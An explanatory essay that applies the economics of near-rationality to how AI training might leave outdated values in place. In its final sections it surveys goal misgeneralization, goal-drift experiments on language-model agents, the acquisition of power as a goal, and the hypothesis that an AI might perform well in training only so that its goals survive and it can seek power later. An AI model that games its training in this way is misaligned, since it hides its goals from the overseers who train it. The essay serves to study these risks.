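# Near-rationality and second-order losses as a reason outdated values go uncorrected

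## Why being slightly wrong costs so little

Near-rationality is a term from economics for behaviour that falls short of the best available but loses the person or firm very little. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the idea in 1985 to explain why firms leave prices and wages alone when conditions change. A small departure from the best choice makes little difference, just as a short step from the top of a smooth hill loses hardly any height. The loss from a small mistake grows with the square of the mistake, so a mistake one-tenth the size causes about one-hundredth of the loss.

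The size of the loss from a mistake affects how long an agent will keep valuing something after the reason for valuing it has weakened. If the loss is tiny, there may be nothing to correct the mistake. Economists have debated this about firms, and a similar question now arises for AI systems, which acquire their habits and preferences from training that rewards good results.

### Decision rules and valuations

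A decision rule assigns an action to every situation an agent might face. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, writes the situation as a number t and the payoff from an action x as f(x, t). The payoff from a rule X is then f(X(t), t), and the rule is optimal if no other action would give a higher payoff at any t. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program, and it need not be aware of having a rule.

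Many decision rules work through valuations, which are the worth that an agent's rule assigns to a thing, a state or an action. In a program, a valuation may be a stored number, but in an animal or a firm, an observer has to infer it from what the agent will give up to get the thing.

Some valuations depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something is simply good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it. A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent's rule gives it worth for its own sake. It has instrumental value if its worth comes only from helping to get something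 else.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind is involved. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choices could reveal which if she learned that vegetables did nothing for her health, because she would then have no reason to eat them if she disliked them.

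An instrumental valuation depends on facts about the world, so it can become outdated when those facts change and the valuation doesn't. The clearest case is a model-free learner, which stores an estimate of what each action is worth but has no model of how its surroundings work. After each try, according to the review *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, the learner moves its estimate by a fraction of the difference between what it expected and what it got. Suppose the estimate is 10, the true worth has dropped to 6, and the fraction is one tenth. One try brings the estimate down to 9.6, and after ten tries it is still about 7.4. The learner cannot adjust at all until it has experienced the consequences of the change, as *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out.

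*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes similar behavior in experiments where animals, after long training on a task, kept performing it when the reward had lost its value or stopped coming. So a valuation becomes outdated when the world changes faster than experience accumulates, or when learning has stopped.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced an outdated valuation. They trained a program to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up one key, so a key was worth having only if it would open a chest. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then moved the program to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its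 way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of its time trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. The program was still following a policy that had worked well when keys were scarcer than chests.

A simpler version reduces the maze to a single choice. An agent spends a share x of its time collecting keys and the rest opening chests. There is a best share, x*, and the agent's return is

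R(x) = 1 − (x − x*)²

so that the most it can earn is 1. While keys were scarce, finding enough of them took a good deal of time, and the best share was 0.30. Keys are now plentiful and the best share has fallen to 0.20, but the agent values keys as it did before and still spends 0.30 of its time on them. (The formula is a textbook simplification of the maze, not a measurement of it.)

The gap, d, is the distance between what the agent does and what would now be best. Here d is 0.10. The agent spends 50% more time on keys than it should, which lowers its return by 1%, from 1 to 0.99. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the standard term "regret" for the shortfall between a policy's return and the highest return it could have earned.

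| Gap d | Share of time on keys | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The loss grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the loss, and shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the loss by a hundred. A loss of this kind is called second-order, while a loss proportional to the gap is first-order. Behaviour is near-rational when it falls short of the best available choice but causes the agent only a second-order loss.

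### Why the first-order term vanishes

The example may look rigged, since the square is written into the formula. But almost any smooth payoff behaves this way close to its peak, and a Taylor expansion shows why. This is the standard way of approximating a smooth curve near a point from its slope there, the rate at which its slope is changing, and so on. For an agent at a distance d from the best action,

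R(x* + d) = R(x*) + R′(x*)·d + ½R″(x*)·d² + smaller terms

where R′ is the slope of the payoff and R″ the rate at which the slope changes. The middle term, R′(x*)·d, is the first-order one. At a peak it has to be zero. If the slope there were positive, the agent could earn more by raising x a little, and if it were negative, by lowering x a little. Either way x* would not have been the peak. This reasoning needs room to move in both directions, which is why the peak must be an interior one, away from the edge of the range of possible actions.

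With the first-order term gone, the loss is approximately

½k·d², where k = −R″(x*)

The number k is the curvature, which measures how sharply the payoff falls on either side of its peak. In the keys example k is 2, which cancels the one-half in the formula, and the loss is exactly d² at any distance. If the peak were ten times as sharp, with k equal to 20, the same gap of 0.1 would reduce the payoff by 0.10, a tenth of its maximum. If it were ten times as gentle, the loss would be 0.001. If the curvature is zero, the peak is flatter still, and the loss shrinks even faster than d² as the error gets smaller.

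"Second-order" describes how a loss grows with the size of the error, and a second-order loss can still be large. Akerlof (2001) passes over this rather quickly in his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior*. He takes a 5 per cent rise in the money supply and shows that firms which leave their prices unchanged lose in proportion to 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. In a footnote, he treats second-order as the mathematical way of expressing "small". The calculation is correct, but the footnote holds only if the curvature of the profit function is moderate, because the loss is 0.0025 multiplied by a factor that depends on that curvature.

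Solving the formula for the gap shows that a small tolerance for loss can allow a large error. If whatever supervises the agent tolerates any loss below some level L, gaps of up to √(2L/k) will survive. With a tolerance of 0.01, the keys agent can spend anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30 of its time on keys, so the outdated share of 0.30 is just within the limit. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter narrows the permitted gap only tenfold, to 0.01.

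### The envelope theorem

This result is closely related to the envelope theorem, which entered economics through the study of consumers and firms in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the theorem, when conditions change slightly, the best attainable payoff changes by as much as it would have if the agent had kept doing exactly what it did before. Sinander gives the familiar reasoning, which splits the change into a direct effect of the new conditions on the payoff from the old action and an indirect effect of switching to a new action. If the agent's old action was already the best one, the indirect effect is zero to first order, for the same reason that the slope at a peak is zero.

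If plentiful keys also make the maze more rewarding, the most the keys agent can earn might rise from 1 to 1.10 as the best share falls from 0.30 to 0.20. An agent that stays at 0.30 would then earn 1.09, so it would collect 90 per cent of the available improvement without changing anything. If conditions moved only half as far, with a maximum of 1.05 and a best share of 0.25, it would collect 95 per cent, and if they moved a tenth as far, it would collect 99 per cent. The agent therefore has less to gain from responding when the change is smaller.

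The envelope theorem does not guarantee that small errors cause only second-order losses, though, as one of Sinander's examples shows. An agent picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x multiplied by t, where t is positive. The best choice is always 1, the top of the range, and the envelope theorem holds. Yet an agent that falls short of 1 by d loses t·d, a first-order loss, because the payoff is still increasing at x = 1.

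### When the result holds

Small errors cause very small losses only if two conditions hold. One is that the payoff is smooth around an interior peak. If the rounded hill in the keys example were pointed instead, with R(x) = 1 − |x − x*|, gaps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 would lower the payoff by 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The loss from the smallest gap would be a hundred times as large as it was on the rounded hill.

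The other condition is that the agent starts at or near the peak. An agent that drifts from a gap of zero to a gap of 0.01 loses 0.0001. If the gap is already 0.20, the same drift raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.0441, an increase 41 times as large, because the payoff falls more steeply farther from the peak. A small error therefore does little harm to an agent that is otherwise getting things right, but each additional error does more harm as they accumulate.

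An outdated valuation plausibly meets this second condition. Because it was once right, the agent starts at the old peak, and its gap is only as wide as the distance the peak has since moved. A valuation that was never right could be any distance from the peak. The arithmetic also assumes that the agent's behaviour shifts gradually as its valuations shift. The gap measures what the agent does, and without this assumption, a slight error in how it values keys could produce a large error in how it spends its time.

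Suppose all of this holds, and the agent is at 0.30 when it could earn one per cent more at 0.20. What happens next depends on whether whatever corrects the agent responds to so small a loss. For a firm, that might be a manager or a competitor. For a program in training, it is an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers a little at a time.

Akerlof and Yellen's work on firms suggests that small losses often don't prompt correction, so the errors that cause them last. Some extend this to AI, arguing that training finds good behaviour only approximately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their analysis, and so leaves room for outdated values that lose little reward. Others reply that even weak pressure will remove such errors if it is steady and lasts long enough. Marklund and colleagues give reason to doubt that the losses are small in the first place. They construct a case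 in which slightly confusing means with ends leads an agent to the worst available result.

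## The view that cheap errors last: Akerlof and Yellen's argument

Akerlof and Yellen wanted to explain why money affects the rest of the economy. Suppose the money supply rises by 5 per cent and everyone knows it. If all firms raise their prices and wages by 5 per cent, an hour's pay buys what it did before and relative prices stay the same, so nobody has a reason to buy, produce or hire more. The New Classical economists of the 1970s, who wanted all of macroeconomics to follow from maximising behaviour, concluded that a foreseen change in the money supply cannot alter output or employment. As Akerlof points out, this conflicts with evidence that monetary policy does alter them.

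Keynesian economists had long explained the effect by assuming that wages or prices change slowly. Their critics asked why a firm would leave its price alone when it could earn more by changing it. In their 1985 article *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Akerlof and Yellen accepted that such a firm is making a mistake and asked how much the mistake costs.

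Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, restate the definition of near-rationality so that it requires the loss of an agent facing a shock of size ε to be second-order in ε. The loss is the difference between what the agent gets and what it could get by maximising while everyone else behaves as before. It therefore excludes any harm the agent's mistake does to others.

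A posted price and a money wage are both valuations in the sense used so far. A firm pays $20 an hour for the work it gets in return, and how hard people work depends on what $20 will buy. If the price level changes and the firm still pays $20, its valuation of an hour's work is outdated. A firm that keeps its old price and wage after such a change is a sticky firm.

### How the model works

The economy consists of many firms, each selling a product slightly different from the others. A firm that charges a little more than its rivals loses some of its customers but keeps the rest, so each firm faces its own demand curve. Its sales are

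X = (p/P)^(−η) × (M/P)

where p is the firm's price, P the average price and M the money supply. The demand elasticity, η, measures how sensitive customers are to price: if it is 3, a price 1 per cent above the average loses the firm about 3 per cent of its sales. The second term, M/P, is what the money supply will buy. When it goes up, every firm sells more.

To produce X, a firm needs workers and effort:

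X = (eN)^α

where N is the number of workers, e is how hard each one works and α is the labour elasticity. If α is 0.5, then 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.5 per cent more output.

Effort depends on the real wage, which is the money wage divided by the average price. Economists call a wage set with this in mind an efficiency wage. Akerlof lists several reasons why better pay might bring more effort, including a sense of fairness and the fear of losing a good job. The firm chooses the wage at which each unit of effort costs it least. At that wage, a 1 per cent raise brings 1 per cent more effort. If it brought more, the firm would gain by raising pay, and if it brought less, the firm would gain by cutting pay.

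The best wage for a firm may well exceed the lowest wage at which it could fill its jobs. Some people who would gladly work at the going rate are then unemployed, and a firm that wants to expand can hire them without raising its pay. If a firm's real wage slips a little, its workers put in slightly less effort, but the firm does not lose its workforce.

At the start, every firm's price and wage maximize its profit. The money supply then changes by a fraction ε. A share β of firms are sticky, meaning they keep their old price and serve whatever customers come. The remaining firms choose the price and wage that maximize their profit, given what the sticky firms do.

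### Why profit hardly moves and employment does

Let S(ε) be the shortfall, meaning a maximising firm's profit minus a sticky firm's. With no shock the two firms are identical, so S(0) = 0. Akerlof and Yellen show that the slope of the shortfall is zero there too:

S′(0) = 0

The extra money changes demand and the average price, which directly affects both firms equally because they start from the same price and wage. The maximising firm also changes its own price and wage, but by the envelope theorem this gains it nothing to first order, so the shortfall begins with a term in ε².

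Akerlof and Yellen show that employment, by contrast, changes in proportion to the shock. No one in the model chooses total employment to maximise anything, so it has no peak where its slope would have to be zero.

The size of the change depends on how the maximising firms respond. They would like to raise their prices along with the money supply, but doing so would send customers to the sticky firms, so they go only part of the way. For each 1 per cent of extra money they raise their prices by θ per cent, where

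θ = (1 − α) / [β(α + η(1 − α)) + (1 − β)(1 − α)]

and total employment rises, to first order, by

(1 − (1 − β)θ)/α + β(1 − β)θ

per cent. The average price goes up by only (1 − β)θ per cent, so the money supply buys more than before and output rises. Dividing by α converts output into labour. The last term is there because pay at the sticky firms buys a little less than it did, their workers put in less effort, and the firms need more of them.

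With a labour elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 3, these formulas give the following responses.

| Share of sticky firms | Rise in employment for each 1% of extra money |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One quarter | 1.25% |
| One half | 1.70% |
| All | 2.00% |

If no firm is sticky, θ is 1 and the New Classical result holds. But when a quarter of firms are sticky, the effect is more than 60 per cent of what it would be if all were, and when half are sticky, it is 85 per cent. The maximising firms don't undo the mistake, because each does best by keeping its price fairly close to other firms' prices.

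### How much a sticky firm loses

Akerlof and Yellen calculated the loss for a range of elasticities and shares of sticky firms. With a labour elasticity of 0.5, a demand elasticity of 3 and half the firms sticky, a change in the money supply that moves employment by 5 per cent costs a sticky firm 0.080 per cent of its profit. If the change moves employment by 10 per cent, the loss nearly quadruples, to 0.306 per cent.

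In this example, a rise of about 2.9 per cent in the money supply increases employment by 5 per cent. The maximising firms raise their prices by 1.1 per cent. The sticky firms, now cheaper than their rivals, sell 4 per cent more than before and take on about 9 per cent more workers. For every $100 of a maximising firm's revenue, a sticky firm takes in $102.29 and pays $35.68 in wages, compared with the maximising firm's $33.33. Its profit is therefore $66.61 instead of $66.67. The sticky firm does noticeably more business, but its extra wages almost exactly offset its extra revenue.

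This example makes the loss look a little too small as a share of profit, because the model has no costs other than wages and so profit is two-thirds of revenue. If a real firm kept a tenth of its revenue as profit and lost the same five cents on every $100 of revenue, the loss would be about half of 1 per cent of profit. That is still small, but a careful accountant might notice it.

The largest loss in Akerlof and Yellen's table is 5.046 per cent. Losses of that size arise when customers are extremely sensitive to price and few firms are sticky. With a demand elasticity of 100, a labour elasticity of 0.75 and a quarter of firms sticky, the model's equations give a loss of about 5 per cent of profit when employment rises by 10 per cent. The sticky firm's price is only a quarter of 1 per cent below its rivals' prices, but so many customers switch to it that it has to employ 39 per cent more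 workers. The loss is still second-order, but the profit function is so sharply curved that the loss is large, and few owners would overlook it.

### Competitive markets

The argument fails for a firm that sets its own price in a perfectly competitive market. If everyone else sells wheat at $10 a bushel, a farm that charges $10.01 sells nothing, and one that charges $9.99 loses a cent on every bushel. Profit rises in a straight line as the farm's price approaches the market price from below, then drops sharply just above it, so the loss from a small error is first-order. The same problem arises with wages if any worker can easily move to a firm that pays a little more. This is why Akerlof and Yellen gave each firm its own demand curve and made effort depend smoothly on pay.

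They suspected, however, that neither feature was essential, and Jones and Stock confirmed this by changing the decision that the rule of thumb governs. In their model all firms accept the market price and the market wage. Maximising firms hire workers until one more would add only as much output as the firm pays for. The near-rational firms hire enough workers to meet whatever demand they see. If such a firm employs L′ workers when the best number is L*, its loss is

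½(L′ − L*)² × P × |F″|

where P is the price of the product and F″ measures how quickly extra workers become less productive. This has the same form as the loss in the keys example, with P × |F″| as the curvature. If output grows with the square root of labour, for example, hiring 5 per cent too many workers costs a firm about 0.06 per cent of its profit.

When demand rises, the near-rational firms hire, which pushes up the real wage. The maximising firms lay off some workers in response, but the higher wage also draws new people into work, so total employment increases. This increase is first-order, as in Akerlof and Yellen's model, but it depends on people being willing to work more for higher pay. If the supply of labour were fixed, the economy could not meet any increase in demand.

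Whether a firm's mistake is cheap can therefore depend on which of its decisions is mistaken. A wheat farm suffers a first-order loss if it sets the wrong price, but only a second-order loss if it hires slightly too many or too few workers. Jones and Stock's firms differ from sticky firms in that they respond to every change in demand, but their way of responding stays fixed.

Jones and Stock also extended the definition to an economy in which shocks keep arriving. A policy is stochastically near-rational if its average loss over time is second-order in the typical size of the shocks. This is a looser standard than the original. In one version of their model, a firm's profit in a given period differs from a maximiser's by an amount proportional to the shock, but the good and bad periods cancel out. The firm's loss in a single bad period is therefore much larger than its average loss.

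The extended model, in which the near-rational firms also pay more than the others, fits the data reasonably well. When the near-rational firms pay 20 per cent more, and the supply of labour responds modestly to wages, the average wage rises by 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output. Jones and Stock compare this with an empirical estimate of 1.5 to 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in unemployment. This makes it more plausible that firms follow the rule, but the evidence is indirect because Jones and Stock did not observe any firm doing so.

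### When small mistakes cause large harm

A first-order change in employment does not necessarily cause a first-order change in people's welfare. Akerlof and Yellen addressed the general problem in a companion paper, *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (*American Economic Review*, 1985). Jones and Stock say it gives a wide range of examples of actions that barely hurt the individual but bring large losses or gains to society. The size of the social effect depends on whether the economy was already distorted.

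Suppose welfare depends on output in the same way that the return depends on time spent on keys in the keys example. If the economy starts at the peak, a change in output of 0.05 lowers welfare by 0.0025. If output starts 0.20 below the peak, welfare is already 0.04 below its maximum. A further fall of 0.05 increases that shortfall to 0.0625, a loss of 0.0225, which is nine times the loss from the same change at the peak. A rise of 0.05 would increase welfare by 0.0175.

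Under monopolistic competition, the kind of market in Akerlof and Yellen's model, the economy produces less than would be best for society. With a demand elasticity of 3, a firm does best by charging 50 per cent more than it costs to produce one more unit, so customers go without goods that they value at more than their cost. Blanchard and Kiyotaki's *Monopolistic Competition, Aggregate Demand Externalities and Real Effects of Nominal Money* (1985) traces the problem to an effect that each firm has on all the others. If every firm and worker cut prices and wages together, the money supply would buy more, demand would rise and everyone would gain. A firm that cuts its price alone produces only a small part of this benefit, and nearly all of that goes to others, so it has no reason to make the cut and output stays too low.

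Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, uses the same distortion in a parallel argument about firms that maximise fully. Changing a price costs something, if only the printing of new menus or catalogues. When demand falls, a firm's old price is too high, but the firm will lower it only if the added profit, which is second-order, exceeds this menu cost. Society's gain from the lower price is first-order. For a 1 per cent fall in demand, Mankiw calculates that the social gain is 23 times the firm's gain if the demand elasticity is 10, and more than 200 times if it is 2.

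Sticky prices do much less harm in a boom. When demand rises, a firm that keeps its old price charges less than the price that would maximize its profit, but its customers buy more of something that was overpriced to begin with. Mankiw shows that an expansion lowers welfare by no more than the menu cost and may well raise it.

Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, noticed that this considerably weakens the case against sticky prices. If shocks go up as often as they go down, the first-order gains and losses average out to zero. In the example above, the loss of 0.0225 and the gain of 0.0175 average to a loss of 0.0025, the same as if the economy had started at the peak. The contrast between a second-order private loss and a first-order social one then doesn't help show that economic fluctuations are harmful on average.

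In Ball and Romer's model, farmers each sell their own produce and buy everyone else's. Ball and Romer also tried removing the distortion with a subsidy that raises normal output to its ideal level. The farmer's loss and society's loss from an unchanged price are then both second-order. Society's loss is still larger, because each sticky price makes total demand less steady, which hurts everyone. In principle, the ratio of society's loss to the farmer's can be arbitrarily large.

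But Ball and Romer found that it was small at realistic values. The table applies their formulas, without the subsidy, to an economy in which the money supply typically differs from its average by 5 per cent. Losses are given as shares of a farmer's income.

| Demand elasticity | Response of labour supply to pay (elasticity) | Loss to a farmer from keeping its own price fixed | Loss per farmer when all keep prices fixed | Ratio |
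|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38% | 0.53% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 0.19% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.075% | 72 |

Ball and Romer regard the values in the first row as plausible. The ratio reaches 72 in the last row mainly because the farmer's own loss is almost zero, and the loss to society is smaller there than in the first row. A high ratio means that the person making the mistake bears very little of the loss, not that the total loss is large. Akerlof and Yellen's assumption about wages may help here, because Ball and Romer suggest that if firms can hire without raising pay, as they can when wages are above the market-clearing level, the private cost of a sticky price may stay low even when workers' willingness to work longer hours is limited.

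The condition about distortions is not always a reliable guide. Jones and Stock's basic model has no externalities, and they expect any benefit from stabilising that economy to be second-order, even though the swings in employment are first-order. But *Small Deviations from Maximizing Behavior in a Simple Dynamic Model* describes a market where traders can enter freely and maximisers put effort into profiting from those who don't maximise. Small mistakes in that market cause a first-order loss of efficiency, whereas a standard static model of it would imply a second-order loss.

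### Why a cheap mistake would last

These results all concern how much a mistake costs. They don't show that the mistake will last unless people also tolerate cheap mistakes, which Akerlof and Yellen's model assumes. They choose the share of sticky firms, β, and nothing in the equations makes it depend on how much stickiness costs. If changing a price were free, a firm that cared only about profit would change it to gain five cents on every $100, or even one cent.

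Mankiw's menu cost supplies the missing reason for a firm to stop short of the best price. It replaces the tolerated loss L in √(2L/k), the formula for the widest gap that survives. With Ball and Romer's plausible values, a menu cost of 0.1 per cent of income keeps a price unchanged through any change in the money supply of up to about 2.6 per cent. But a firm that keeps its price because changing it would cost more than it would bring in is not making a mistake. The argument then applies only where correcting an error has a cost of its own.

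Akerlof's answer in his Nobel lecture is psychological. People simplify their decisions with rules of thumb that leave out whatever makes little difference to the result. This is plausible but slightly circular. A firm can't know that a factor makes little difference until it has worked out the difference, and by then it has done most of the work the rule was supposed to save. The firm could have learned from experience which factors to ignore, but that would give it less reason to ignore them after conditions had changed. Whether people actually leave cheap errors alone cannot be settled from the model alone and requires evidence from experiments and records of behaviour.

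The argument also explains little about how long an error lasts. In Jones and Stock's basic model, the near-rational firm follows its rule only in the short run, and in the long run it hires as a maximiser would. They do not explain what ends the short run. It may end when the gap grows too large for the firm to ignore. If a sticky firm in Akerlof and Yellen's main example did not adjust through four equal increases in the money supply, its loss would be at least sixteen times as large as after one, or well over 1 per cent of profit. Shocks that alternated in direction would keep bringing the best price back towards the old one, and the firm might never have a strong reason to act.

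In either case, the firm acts on its own loss. The people who lose their jobs in a slump because prices are too high may suffer far more than the firms that set those prices, but their losses do not appear in any firm's accounts. A larger social loss does not speed up the correction unless some of it comes back to the firm as lost profit or someone outside the firm, such as a central bank, steps in. Something similar could happen in AI training if an outdated value reduced reward only slightly during training and did its damage elsewhere.

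## The view that AI training leaves room for outdated values

If a firm with sticky prices changes them, it does so because it is losing profit. In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task and gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lost reward is the counterpart of the firm's lost profit. If a small loss of reward leads to little adjustment, an outdated valuation could last through training much as an old price lasts through a change in the money supply.

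*What goals will AIs have?* lists hypotheses about an imagined future system called Agent-3. In one example, Agent-3 begins reinforcement learning by playing thousands of computer games, many of which display a score, and comes to want such numbers to go up. Its training then moves on to coding and office work. If someone later added a score counter to its office messaging software, Agent-3 would lose some working time trying to raise the number.

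### The argument step by step

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Early in training, an agent comes to value something because it helps to earn reward.
2. The thing later becomes less useful, or the agent becomes able to work out for itself when it is useful.
3. Keeping the old valuation now costs the agent only a little reward.
4. Training presses only weakly on behaviour that costs little reward.
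5. The valuation therefore stays, and the agent may come to pursue the thing for its own sake.

Agents learn to pursue useful means, as the maze program did when it hoarded keys. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes another case, in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for evading the seekers, but they learned to build shelters out of objects lying around. Means that help with many different tasks may be the most likely to become lasting goals. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests that an AI might develop a drive to learn things, to accumulate resources or to avoid repetition. Three of the people behind the list gave chances of 50, 50 and 80 per cent that such goals, or other proxies for reward, would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour, though they felt "extremely uncertain".

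A valuation can become unnecessary without any change in the world. A simple agent that uses keys to open chests may need a standing preference for keys because it cannot plan. Once it can count the chests and work out how many keys it needs, the preference adds nothing. The preference will usually favor the same choice as the calculation. Where the two differ, the preference may change only choices that were nearly tied, so each wrong choice loses almost nothing. If the world changes modestly, the loss is still second-order.

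The final step of the argument requires more than persistent behaviour. An agent may gather surplus keys only because it still expects to find more chests. As with Alice and her vegetables, the test is whether it keeps gathering keys once it knows there are no more chests. A training process that allows the behaviour allows both agents that would stop and agents that would continue, and the argument does not establish which kind will result.

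### Intrinsification

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the process by which something valued as a means comes to be valued as an end. Their main example is money, which people are not born wanting, though many come to want more of it even when they have nothing in particular to buy. Experiments suggest that receiving money can activate an adult's reward system in the same way as a pleasant taste. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* attributes this to association. Having money usually coincides with getting something desirable, and the link strengthens until money is rewarding by itself. An AI might likewise become attached to conditions that often accompany its successes, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about power. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and the evidence they give for intrinsification comes from people.

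Association explains how an attachment to money might form, but not why it would survive further training. If money stopped buying things, the same kind of learning should gradually weaken the attachment. On the near-rationality account, this might not happen because money is so often useful that wanting slightly too much of it rarely does any harm. Hendrycks and colleagues expect goals to drift because AIs will keep adapting after their initial training, whereas the danger on the near-rationality account is that AIs adapt too weakly to remove an old goal.

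### Agents that must switch back from a means to an end

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) use "intrinsification" to mean that an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. They looked for early signs of it in a simulated stock market, where a language model played a portfolio manager whose lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions were to first maximise profits, as a step towards that goal, and to return to minimising emissions once it had met a target, such as $5 billion under management.

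The researchers decided in advance when the agent would reach the target and made sure that by then over 95 per cent of the portfolio was in the profit-seeking stocks. The agent had to notice that it had succeeded, put new money into low-emission companies and sell its old holdings. Its instructions explicitly required the sale.

Arike and colleagues then watched the agent for ten simulated quarters and compared it with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. One score measured how much less of its available budget the tested agent put into the right stocks. If the comparison agent put in 80 per cent and the tested agent put in 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. A second score measured how much more of its portfolio the tested agent still held in the old stocks at the end. The researchers ran each version of the test 20 times.

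The results varied widely among the four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for wrong buying in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit it was only slightly slow to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old holdings it failed to sell. Across the models, failure to sell was larger than wrong buying.

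Haiku's behaviour looks rather like a sticky firm's, but the resemblance is limited. Keeping the old stocks was not a minor mistake, because the failure grew in direct proportion to the amount kept. There was also no training under way that could have corrected it. The agents' goals came from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues acknowledge that goals a model acquires in training might behave differently.

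The agents may not have come to value profit at all. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's side of the first phase with meaningless strings, longer strings still led to more drift. Filling the same space with one long, repetitive message generally had much less effect. This suggests the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

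A follow-up makes imitation more plausible. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, with low emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the lasting one. After a first phase of 32 quarters, most of the models kept drift low, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched goals. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

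Those models had inherited the stocks from another model, so they could not have become attached to the temporary goal by pursuing it themselves. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a similar takeover. These experiments show that an agent can continue with a means after its purpose has gone, but they provide little evidence about whether training would allow this.

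### Slack

*On "slack" in training* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023), part of a long report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, uses "slack" to mean how much less-than-best behaviour a training process leaves in place. A low-slack process is like a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in making profits, while a high-slack process is like a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch and pursue their own projects, as long as they sometimes bring in some profit. The fact that a model could be earning more reward is a strong reason to doubt that training would produce it if slack is low, but not if slack is high.

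Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to help people with science and develops curiosity as a general drive. Curiosity is useful for science, but following it would sometimes make the model less helpful than it could be. Low-slack training probably would not produce such a model, but high-slack training might.

Slack here corresponds roughly to the tolerated loss L in the formula for the widest gap that survives. That gap shrinks only with the square root of L, so even fairly strict training could leave some excess curiosity in place.

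Carlsmith does not measure how much slack real training has. He guesses that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, currently has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns what helps to earn reward. He thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. He leans towards wanting less of it, because slack makes a model's goals harder to predict and he sees little reason to expect the resulting departures from maximum reward to be good.

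Carlsmith also says he has no great way of making the idea much more precise and that thinking in these terms may mislead. The analogy with a firm's tolerance may be part of the difficulty. A manager can decide to ignore losses below a certain amount, but a training algorithm need not contain such a threshold. Whether an error survives could depend instead on how long training lasts, how noisy the rewards are and how often the error comes up.

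Low slack would not remove every unwanted goal, either. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in an environment where nothing else is gold. A model whose goal is gold things in general does exactly as well as one whose goal is gold coins, so even the most demanding training process has nothing to correct. The broader goal would reduce the model's reward only in a situation that distinguished the two goals, such as one where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins.

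### Goals that make no difference to reward

*Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* makes the much stronger claim that training may not affect a capable agent's goal at all. If the agent knows that it is in training and that poor performance would change its goals, then an agent that wants paperclips should earn as much reward as it can now, so that it still wants paperclips afterwards. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, so all such agents would behave identically in training, and replacing one goal with another would not change the reward. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers using the gradient, which is the rate at which reward would change with small changes to those numbers. Because changing the goal would not change the reward, the gradient on the goal is zero.

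An agent like this would stop gathering surplus keys during training even if it loved keys, and might start again later. The near-rational agent instead gathers slightly too many keys during training and loses a little reward as a result. If it reduced the share of its time spent on keys from 0.30 to 0.29, its return would rise from 0.99 to 0.9919. Enough training might lower the share all the way to 0.20, depending on how training algorithms respond to such small gains. If the return were 0.99 whatever the share, training would not push the share in either direction.

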